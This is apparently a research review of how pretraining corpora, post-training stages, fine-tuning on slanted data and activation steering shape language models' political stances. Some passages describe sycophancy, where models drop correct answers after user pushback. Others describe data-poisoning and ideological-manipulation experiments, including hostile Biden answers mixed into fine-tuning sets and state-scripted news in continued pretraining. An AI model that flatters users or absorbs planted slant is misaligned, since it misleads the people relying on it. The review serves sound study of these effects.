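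If a corpus shapes the model trained on it, the model's answers should match that corpus better than others. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh et al., 2025) compared eight models with five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. OLMo's assistant model correlated at 0.63 with Dolma, its own pretraining corpus. But GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data are secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other public corpora. A model can evidently match a corpus even when there is no sign that the model trained on it.

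Most of the models' answers correlated only weakly with the opinions of surveyed Americans, which is some evidence against public opinion as the common cause, though people who write online may differ from those who answer surveys. For Llama 3 70B, the evidence didn't favour either explanation. Its answers correlated at 0.53 with the corpus that stood in for its training data and at 0.48 with the opinions of Democrats, and the difference was not significant in a test that allowed for both correlations using the same model answers. Llama 3 70B had also scored the documents, so its judgement affected both the corpus scores and the answers compared with them.

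Ceron and colleagues' data are poorly suited to this test because the four pretraining corpora are too alike. The average correlation between their stances was 0.96, so a model that matches one corpus will usually match the others too.

### Does filtering change a corpus's politics?

The four corpora went through different quality filters and still lean the same way, with the same 0.96 correlation, which suggests that ordinary filtering has little effect on a corpus's broad political direction. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of a stance. If a filter halved every stance score in a corpus, the old and new scores would correlate perfectly. On foreign policy and free-market economics, stances in The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly in size from those in the more heavily curated Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3.

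Comparing filtered corpora also can't reveal a shift that all the filters cause. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a standard quality filter on US high-school newspapers and found that it favoured those from cities, larger schools, and areas with more educated residents and more expensive homes. If every corpus went through a similar filter, they could all have shifted in the same direction.

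The effect of a filter can also depend on the corpus. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied social stereotypes, which differ from political leanings. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised a model's stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points with another.

None of this shows that deliberate political curation would fail, because quality filters don't select documents by their politics. In the Dolma 3 sample, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 7,936, or 1.7% of the sample. A developer who wanted equal numbers could remove that many left-leaning documents, many of which a political classifier could find, and keep more than 98% of the sample. Developers could also remove particular sources, such as the Chinese state media that researchers have found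 in open training data. Only training experiments can show whether such changes would alter a model's answers.

### Following a model through training

OLMo's developers publish the base model and a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers, often to problems whose solutions software can check. If an evaluator gives every checkpoint the same prompts, a difference between two consecutive checkpoints must come from the stage between them or from chance.

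All the OLMo 3 checkpoints that Ceron and colleagues tested leaned the same way on each issue, though the base model's stances were weaker. The correlation with the training data was 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after SFT, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that pretraining had already established the pattern.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing models' lean towards Democrats mainly to post-training. They gave 46 policy questions from a US election survey to the base and assistant versions of three models. The base models were mostly near the political centre, while all three assistants were close to strong Democrats. From base to assistant, the share of conservative answers fell from 46% to 20% for Qwen 2.5, from 37% to 20% for Falcon 3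 and from 26% to 17% for Llama 3.1.

The two teams tested different models with different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Base models are also hard to compare with assistants because they have had no training in answering questions, so misreading or a response habit may put their scores near zero. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, after adjustment for such habits, models' answers to US census questions were closer to random choice than to the answers of any US state's population.

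Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose whichever option came first, "support" or "oppose", on every question. The other three base models mostly kept their answers when the order was reversed, so a preference for the first option can't explain their scores. A habit of answering "support" could still explain them, because the survey includes both liberal and conservative proposals.

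Assistants also choose neutral answers more often than base models. When Osman and colleagues had models react to politicians' posts, the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% in Gemma's base version to 22.1% in its assistant version, and from 0% to 11.4% in Llama's. Including or excluding such answers can change the result. Qwen's assistant was slightly less consistent than its base version when the researchers included neutral and "not sure" responses (54.2% against 56.5%), but more consistent when they excluded them (70.3% against 63.0%).

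Researchers can compare base models and assistants on a task that suits both. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) tested models by showing them a person's answers to part of a questionnaire and having them predict that person's answer to another question. The examples teach the format, so base models mostly reply "yes" or "no" as required. However, assistants were generally more accurate at this task, so ability still affects the comparison.

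Early OLMo 2 checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer even when shown five examples. Instead of evaluating answers, Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes grew mostly in the first 7% of pretraining, as general language ability developed, and then stayed fairly stable.

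They also found that chance affects scores for narrow categories more than overall scores. Across ten seeds of a small Pythia model, one benchmark's overall score varied by 3.9 percentage points, but its score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. If political scores behave similarly, a change on a single issue between two checkpoints from one training run could easily be due to chance.

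### Finding the stage does not identify the data

Comparing training stages can leave many questions unanswered, as a study of a non-political trait shows. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether OLMo models favour harmless tasks over harmful ones. In each prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A model with no preference should assign heads and tails equal probability. Nguyen used 400 versions of the prompt, balancing the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each.

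In OLMo 3.1 Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the preference for the harmless outcome was near zero in the base model and after SFT, then jumped at the DPO stage. In OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model that also went through DPO, the preference did not appear at any stage. Nguyen suggests that the models differ because of their preference data, since the Instruct pairs rank chat responses while the Think pairs contrast a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's.

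That is plausible, but the two training pipelines also differ in other ways, any of which could matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the pipelines for the smaller 7-billion-parameter versions. Both DPO stages use the same pool of prompts, but the Instruct stage switches reasoning off and adds longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT. SFT for the Instruct model also starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and uses different examples.

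Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, went further by retraining OLMo 3 on altered data. They measured how often it abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage, but the preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually right. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had linked to sycophancy had little effect.

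The sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small Qwen model wrote the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues trained on only these pairs, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. A search of the data for sycophantic text would have found almost nothing, because the signal was spread across many pairs that each looked harmless. A political lean could in principle enter a model the same way.

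The effect of a dataset also depends on the training method and on what the model had already learned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama models to favour the survey answers of Democrats or Republicans, then trained them further on an equal mixture. The mixture largely removed the preference under SFT but left most of it in place under DPO. An evaluator who saw no change at the DPO stage therefore couldn't conclude that the data were balanced, or that the same data would have had no effect at another stage.

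To test whether the data matter, researchers have to keep the starting model and training method the same and change only the dataset. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for supervised fine-tuning with two popular datasets. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive stance by 15. The choice of dataset therefore changed the model's stance, but WildChat and Alpaca differ in both topic and style, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

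## Experiments that fine-tune a model on slanted data

Researchers who write their own training data can avoid the mismatch between Bhatia and colleagues' two datasets by writing opposing answers to the same questions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat did this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers at a time. Their economics answers were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians, but training on them changed how the model wrote about crime, health and the environment.

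### Earlier work with partisan text

Earlier researchers mostly used openly partisan data. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on either 9,000 examples from Truth Social or 11,000 from left-leaning parts of Reddit. The models moved in the expected directions, but many of the test prompts asked about Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders or the Republican Party, which partisan posts often discuss. Raw posts worked less well than posts converted into questions and answers.

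Fine-tuning on a small amount of slanted data can make a model's answers politically biased. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues mixed 25 to 100 hostile answers about Joe Biden, written by Claude in the manner of a Fox News personality, into sets of 5,000 examples. After fine-tuning on these sets, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score, though the test consisted of further questions about Biden. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that fine-tuning on 1,000 openly ideological answers also changed models' leanings on topics those answers didn't cover.

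### Opposing answers to the same questions

For the main experiment, Graham and colleagues had Claude write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment and recommends a narrow base with low rates. The left-leaning answer stresses that wealth is concentrated at the top and recommends taxing capital income more fully. These two answers differ mainly in which facts and aims they put first, as do the two immigration answers at the start of this report.

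The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, and did the same for other subjects:

| Subject | Examples per set | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right, left, balanced, each in an academic and an assistant tone |
| Business and finance | 62 | Right, left, balanced |
| Musical taste | 100 | Country fan (right-coded), pop and hip-hop fan (left-coded) |
| Musical appreciation | about 150 | Classical snob, fan of all genres |
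| Workplace policy | 50 | Diversity-focused only |
| Food safety | 100 | Scientific, accurate in a wellness tone, pseudoscientific |

They then asked each model about unrelated topics, five times per prompt. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), with instructions to look for implicit signals such as what an answer emphasises or omits. This comes closer to measuring framing than a questionnaire does, although the score combines framing with stance. For each category of prompts,

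shift = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before

On the environment, for example, the original model averaged 0.63. Training on right-leaning economics lowered this to about 0.38, a shift of −0.25. The researchers define the breadth of the effect as the range of categories whose shift differs significantly from zero.

### How far the slant spread

The right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right in all ten ideological categories, by between 0.13 (cultural taste) and 0.32 (criminal justice). The left-leaning answers moved it to the left in all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. Its answers shifted even on everyday subjects such as food and leisure. On a control set about hobbies, with questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, the shifts were only −0.02 and +0.05.

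Practical advice had similar effects. Training on the business and finance answers produced about three-quarters of the shift that academic economics produced, and training on the 50 workplace answers produced about 90% of the shift that left-leaning economics produced. However, the workplace set had no right-leaning or balanced counterpart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its slant from the effect of training on workplace advice in general.

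Some results were unexpected. The classical snob became more left-wing on the environment and non-Western politics, perhaps because a music professor is not obviously conservative. Fine-tuning also affected choices between literal directions. The model trained on right-leaning economics chose starboard over port 58% of the time, up from 47%, while its choices between east and west stayed at 50%. Graham and colleagues think the shift toward starboard may be a shallow association between words.

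The food-safety experiment shows that tone can spread too. One set of training answers kept the scientific content but was written in the style of a wellness magazine. On a scale from scientific (0) to credulous (1), training on this set moved the model's answers about health by 0.48 and its answers about architecture by 0.53. It also moved answers to the hobby questions by 0.27, so part of the effect was probably a general change in writing style.

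### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers without making them more liberal or more conservative overall. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 to name favourite teams from coastal states and another to name teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, but their answers changed in similar ways. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both supported abortion. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its increased support for gun rights might have looked like a learned regional stereotype.

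Terry suggests that the models had learned to voice opinions or had become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal model wrote, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". But in the economics experiment, fine-tuning on opposing answers to the same questions moved the model in opposite directions, which incoherence or a new readiness to voice opinions can't easily explain.

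The balanced economics answers are a matched control because they have the same questions, tone and author as the slanted ones. Fine-tuning on them moved the model 0.05 to the right on average, while the right-leaning and left-leaning answers each moved it 0.20 in their own direction. Relative to the control, the right-leaning answers moved the model 0.15 to the right and the left-leaning answers moved it 0.25 to the left.

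Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1, but the model may simply have learned to be balanced. Its average scores in the ten categories ranged from 0.54 to 0.65 before the balanced training and from about 0.51 to 0.54 afterwards, so every category moved towards the neutral score of 0.50.

Academic prose might also have suggested a conservative professor, whatever the answers said. To test this, the researchers had Claude rewrite the answers in the tone of a chat assistant without changing their claims. They also gave the models a forced-choice test, which needs no grader. It had 159 items, each offering a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The table gives the shift in the free-text score and in the share of left-leaning choices:

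| Economics answers | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right, academic | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| Right, assistant | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Balanced, academic | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Balanced, assistant | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Left, academic | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Left, assistant | +0.16 | +0.13 |

The shifts remained when the tone changed, so academic style can't fully explain them. The assistant tone made the shifts smaller in free text but made the rightward shift larger on the forced-choice test. Using only one of these tests could have led to the wrong conclusion about tone.

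Option order affected the forced-choice results too. The model trained on right-leaning academic answers chose the left-leaning answer 23% of the time when it was listed second and 62% of the time when it was listed first. The original model did so 61% and 78% of the time, so fine-tuning had strengthened an existing preference for the first option. The researchers initially always listed the right-leaning answer first. That order alone would have put the shift at −0.38, compared with an average of −0.27 across both orders.

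GPT-4.1 graded copies of itself, which might have distorted the free-text scores. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers, the shifts they measured correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones but differed in size. By GPT-4o's grades, training on right-leaning answers moved the model 0.14 and training on left-leaning answers moved it 0.24. By Claude's, the figures were 0.21 and 0.15. The experiment therefore can't show which slant is easier to teach.

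Questionnaires written by people showed the same directions of change but not always the same final position. After training on right-leaning academic economics, the model was right of centre in free text but still scored −4.00 on the economic axis of the Political Compass (up from −8.38) and agreed most with the Greens on the Wahl-O-Mat. The country fan moved much further, to +3.38 on the same axis, and agreed most with the AfD, the most right-wing party in the German parliament.

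Claude wrote nearly all the training answers, so the effect might depend on a quirk of synthetic text. But fine-tuning on 147 questions and answers published by right-leaning think tanks moved the model by −0.07, and fine-tuning on 92 from left-leaning ones moved it by +0.11. These sets are a weaker test of slant because they cover different topics. The right-leaning set is mainly about taxes, while the left-leaning set is mainly about guns, immigration and the minimum wage.

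### Dilution and a second model

A model fine-tuned only on slanted economics answers might generalise the slant more than one fine-tuned on varied data. Graham and colleagues therefore mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming and everyday tasks. The leftward shift halved to +0.10 and remained significant in all ten categories. The rightward shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and remained significant in only two. GPT-4.1 itself wrote the generic answers, so they may have reinforced the model's original behaviour as well as diluting the slant.

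The researchers also repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They describe the results as consistent in direction but smaller, with the left-leaning economics answers moving the model by +0.087 and the right-leaning ones by −0.039. But among the controls, balanced economics answers moved Gemma further to the right (−0.060) than the right-leaning ones did, and scientific answers about food safety moved it almost as far (−0.032). The free-text results therefore show no sign that the right-leaning slant itself moved Gemma to the right.

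Gemma's forced-choice results fall in the expected order. It picked the left-leaning option 21% of the time after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training, compared with 39% before fine-tuning. But the researchers report reversing the order of the options only for GPT-4.1, so a stronger tendency to pick the first option could account for part of the difference.

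They trained only one model on each dataset, so their confidence intervals show how much the results vary between prompts, but not between training seeds. For GPT-4.1, the academic, assistant and business versions all moved in the same directions, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though the exact shift in any single category is less certain.

### What training adds to a prompt

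GPT-4.1 probably already associated free-market economics with other conservative views, since the same writers often hold both. A prompt can bring out such an association without any training. To measure how much training adds, Graham and colleagues put five randomly chosen training questions and answers in the untuned model's system prompt. They told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and then calculated

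amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from five examples in the prompt

The results for criminal justice were:

| Economics answers | Fine-tuning | Five examples | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.31 | +0.11 | −0.42 |
| Left | +0.18 | +0.19 | about 0 |

Fine-tuning on the right-leaning answers moved the model 0.31 to the right, whereas showing the untuned model examples of the same answers moved it 0.11 to the left. With leftward shifts counted as positive, amplification is −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42. For the left-leaning answers, five examples were enough to produce the whole shift.

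The size of the shift alone isn't enough to distinguish new learning from a character the model could already play. Amplification is the part of the shift that appears only after the weights change, calculated by subtracting the part that examples in the prompt bring out. Even if amplification is zero, fine-tuning has had an effect, because the model now leans that way without examples in its prompt.

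On economics questions, the examples reproduced most of the shift (−0.21 of −0.26 for the right-leaning answers and +0.17 of +0.24 for the left-leaning ones). On other topics, right-leaning training added significantly to the prompt's effect in all ten categories, by 0.07 to 0.42. Left-leaning training did so in seven, by at most 0.10.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the prompt's format. On criminal justice, examples from the classical snob and the fan of all genres also moved the untuned model to the left, by 0.19 and 0.22. Perhaps the instruction to keep a perspective and values encouraged GPT-4.1 to voice liberal views it already had. Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning versions cancels any effect that the format has on both:

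gap after fine-tuning = 0.18 − (−0.31) = 0.49

gap from examples = 0.19 − 0.11 = 0.08

Averaged over all ten categories, the gap between the two sides is 0.40 with fine-tuning and 0.16 with prompting, so fine-tuning separated them about two and a half times as far.

Fine-tuning also used far more data than prompting. The model saw 200 answers four times each during fine-tuning, but only five answers, once each, in the prompt. A prompt containing all 200, roughly 30,000 words, would be a fairer comparison, and GPT-4.1 can accept one that long.

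Amplification also depends on how well the untuned model follows prompts. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) found that fine-tuning substantially changed the ideology of Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3, while explicit prompts made only minor refinements. But Bućan and colleagues moved other models by tens of points with personas in the system prompt. If prompts have little effect on a model, amplification will be large even when fine-tuning has only an ordinary effect.

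### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also used 85 prompts that invited extreme right-wing answers and 85 that invited extreme left-wing ones. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme):

| Training answers | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
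| Economics, left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country fan | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop and hip-hop fan | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Pseudoscientific food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Some prompts were simple questions. When asked what it thought about Black people, the model trained on right-leaning economics attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Other prompts asked for an extreme argument. The left-leaning model defended political violence when asked for the best case for violent revolution, so that defense is weaker evidence about its defaults.

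In the first run, the balanced economics answers raised the right-wing score as much as the right-leaning ones did. When the researchers reran the right-wing prompts with more replies per prompt, the scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 after balanced training and 0.40 after right-leaning training. The increase after balanced training was therefore more than half as large as the increase after right-leaning training. Fine-tuning itself may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse or correct such requests.

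The two musical-taste models differ far more on the right-wing prompts (0.65 versus 0.28), which is better evidence that slant matters. The pseudoscience model became extreme in both directions, but it was the only one whose mathematics score fell substantially.

### A partisan direction inside a model

These experiments compare a model's text before and after training but do not examine its internal workings. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, June 2026) instead altered a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and looked for a pattern in the activations that separated Republicans from Democrats.

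Tam found a direction at layer 18 of 32, meaning a weighted combination of the activations, that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Given a random tweet from each party, it ranked them correctly 94.5% of the time. When asked directly, the model identified the author's party only 64.4% of the time, so its activations contained more partisan information than its answers did.

Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 prompts. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a description of comprehensive coverage. When pushed right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the phrase, apparently falsely, to a Republican congressman. Some completions differed mainly in framing, such as those describing Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class or as a representative of the radical left. Suggested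 places to live changed from cities like Portland and Seattle to ones like Omaha and Tulsa, while advice on home energy hardly changed.

The direction clearly affects output, but it doesn't consistently move it left or right as intended. On expanding the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a warning against the idea, and the rightward push ended with a defence of its legality. When Tam removed the direction, the description of Sanders became neutral, but the completion on Medicare for All was conservative and the one on repealing Obamacare was liberal. Repeating the experiment with random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

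Tam leaves open whether the model's lean comes from the pretraining corpus or from post-training. The existence of a partisan direction doesn't settle this, because a model trained on equal amounts of Republican and Democratic text could have one without leaning either way. Distinguishing the parties would still help it predict the next word. Applying the same method to the base model and later checkpoints would help show when the direction and the lean appeared.

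In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on one topic at a time, and identified neurons whose activity differed between the versions on all six topics. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics. Freezing the neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread of slant to other topics by about 20% on average, so most of the spread probably doesn't depend on them.

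### Can these results predict the effect of curating a corpus?

Fine-tuning needs little training data, so researchers can test many controls. The 22 GPT-4.1 models in the ideological generalisation study used about 3.2 million training tokens (word fragments) in total, while pretraining a single modern model takes trillions. A slant in the training data on one subject changed GPT-4.1's answers on others, even when the questions and the author were held constant. Developers who curate economics articles should therefore also test the model on crime and health.

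The size of the effect doesn't carry over to pretraining, and the direction may not either. The economics answers contained nothing about crime, so the link between the two subjects must have come from earlier training. Fine-tuning can only reveal the links that one finished model already has, and a curated pretraining corpus could strengthen or weaken those links.

Fine-tuning examples show the assistant how to answer, whereas pretraining teaches the model to predict text by many different writers without adopting any one writer's voice as its own. The weak results from fine-tuning on raw posts in *PoliTune* suggest that this difference matters.

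Slanted text also makes up a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus. GPT-4.1's rightward shift nearly vanished when half the training examples were generic, yet in the study by Bowen and colleagues, 2% slanted examples were enough to bias models against Biden. The effect of dilution evidently depends on the data and on how close the test is to the training topic, so neither result gives a reliable estimate for a corpus in which perhaps one document in 20 is political.

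Post-training may reverse or hide the effects of a change made in pretraining. The researchers didn't test for this, because they evaluated the fine-tuned models right after adding the slant. Curators also often remove documents instead of adding them, and an experiment that adds 200 right-leaning answers can't show what would happen if a developer removed a million left-leaning pages.

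## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The most direct way to test whether a model's politics come from its pretraining corpus is to change the corpus and train again. Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so researchers often continue pretraining an existing model on documents they have chosen.

### Six partisan corpora

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, changed the pretraining data for two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit, which gave them six corpora of about the same size. The centrist Reddit text came from forums that weren't about politics. They removed hateful posts to avoid creating models that produce hateful text.

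RoBERTa and GPT-2 predate chat assistants, so the researchers had to infer their answers to the Political Compass. Because RoBERTa fills in missing words, they gave it each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". They had GPT-2 generate ten responses to each proposition and used a classifier to label whether each one agreed with it.

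The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning corpora and right after training on right-leaning ones. Left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, but most of the other shifts were small. On average, news text changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points and its economic score by 0.90, while Reddit text changed them by 1.60 and 0.61. Guessing alone can put an economic score about 2 points off centre, so economic shifts of less than 1 point are weak evidence by themselves, and the general agreement in direction is better evidence.

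Feng and colleagues suspected that the shifts were small because the added corpora were small or the models had trained on them only briefly, so they trained RoBERTa for longer on a larger amount of partisan text. Its social score moved somewhat but did not approach either end of the scale, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

They also looked for political effects outside the questionnaire. They fine-tuned four partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples of hate speech and tested how well each version detected it. The overall scores were almost identical, at 88.3% to 88.8%, but results varied with the group targeted. The version trained on left-leaning news scored higher than the one trained on right-leaning news at detecting hatred of LGBTQ+ people (90.2% against 88.9%) and lower at detecting hatred of Christians (87.8% against 89.6%). These gaps are small, but they show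 that similar overall scores can hide political differences.

Neither RoBERTa nor GPT-2 went through post-training, so the study can't show whether a shift in a base model persists after a developer turns the model into an assistant.

### Government scripts in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies. They traced political text from Chinese newspapers into training corpora, then looked for its effects in the answers of commercial assistants. They chose China partly because its government's influence on newspapers can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, and earlier research had linked 530,694 published articles to such scripts. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, and call both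 sources state-coordinated media.

They first searched for this text in CulturaX, an open web corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents. Software compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state articles and scored the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Of the pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one research assistant judged that 86% involved copying, and another judged that 95% did.

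About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. When Waight and colleagues searched for passages copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, the original matches outnumbered the Wikipedia matches by about 12 to 1. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, which is higher because it counts only pages with a Chinese Wikipedia web address, not passages copied elsewhere.

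Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which may be the most useful result for anyone who curates data. Official phrases had spread across the Chinese web, often as a few passages on a page with other content. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore remove only a small part of this text.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised the phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and did so at least as often as they completed the ordinary ones.

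Because official language is repetitive, the researchers checked whether the state phrases were easier to guess. They counted how each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to complete. The models had probably seen the text in training, but a model can memorise a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it.

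### Three corpora for one model

To test whether state text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open base model with 13 billion parameters. Its original corpus contained very little Chinese and so almost no Chinese state media. They trained one copy on each of three corpora:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that followed government scripts.
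- **Unscripted news:** other articles from China's state-controlled press, which the researchers matched one to one with the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- **Random web text:** Chinese documents from CulturaX of similar length, with very little overlap with the state articles.

They saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave the original model and every checkpoint the same post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English. Since the post-training was identical, it can't by itself explain a difference between the resulting models.

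Each model answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. GPT-4o compared every answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer was chosen, and 50% means no change. This measure combines stance and framing, because an answer can favour a government by defending it or by leaving out its failures.

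After only 6,400 examples, each at most 512 tokens long, the model trained on scripted news won almost 80% of its comparisons. With 144 questions, the 95% interval around 80% is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 144) = 0.80 ± 0.065

or roughly 73% to 87%, so chance differences between questions can't explain the result. The other two corpora also raised the win rate, but by less.

The three corpora are useful because each comparison removes some of the possible explanations:

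| Comparison | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Random web text against no extra training | Anything about extra Chinese text, including its opinions |
| Unscripted news against random web text | News style, subject matter, date, and state control of the press |
| Scripted news against unscripted news | The government's scripts, and differences the matching missed |

The random web text shows that part of the rise came with Chinese text of any kind. If the researchers had trained only the first copy, they might have attributed the whole rise to the scripts. Chinese text may be more favourable to China than English text because of its writers' own opinions or because censors have removed criticism. The random sample may also contain state influence that the search missed. Waight and colleagues say their two sources capture only some of the government's direct intervention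 in the media and almost none of its indirect effects.

The original model's poor Chinese may also have affected the results, because additional training could have helped it write fuller answers, which the grader might have found more flattering. But a more favourable answer isn't necessarily a better one. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on random web text replied that they are and that China has a multi-party electoral system, while the original model had called them fair "to a certain extent".

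The contrast between scripted and unscripted news is the strongest evidence that the content of the articles matters, but the articles were only loosely matched by topic. The categories were as broad as "business and finance" and "local politics", so an article praising a party congress might be paired with one reporting a council meeting. The unscripted articles also came from the state-controlled press, so the comparison isolates the effect of scripting and probably understates the overall effect of state control.

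A win rate doesn't measure the size of a change. A model that was very slightly more favourable on every question would win 100% of its comparisons, while one that was much more favourable on half the questions and unchanged on the rest would win about 75%. GPT-4o therefore also rated each answer on its own. Scripted news again raised favourability more than the other corpora did.

One example shows that the change could be large. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web text both answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described the system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country".

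### How far the training experiment can be trusted

Waight and colleagues don't report repeating any of the three runs with another seed, so their intervals reflect the choice of questions but not randomness in training. They did repeat the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a setting that let training adjust fewer weights. Scripted news had similar effects both times. These runs only partly substitute for new seeds, but they make it unlikely that the main result is due to chance.

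The size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the gap between the original model and the others shrank. So the effect of a corpus can depend on post-training unrelated to politics.

The order of training also matters because models tend to retain more of what they were trained on last. Here the state news came at the end of pretraining, undiluted by other text. In a commercial corpus, it would be scattered among trillions of words, and a much longer post-training would follow. The researchers acknowledge this and present the experiment as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, not as an estimate of its strength in a commercial model.

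### The same question in two languages

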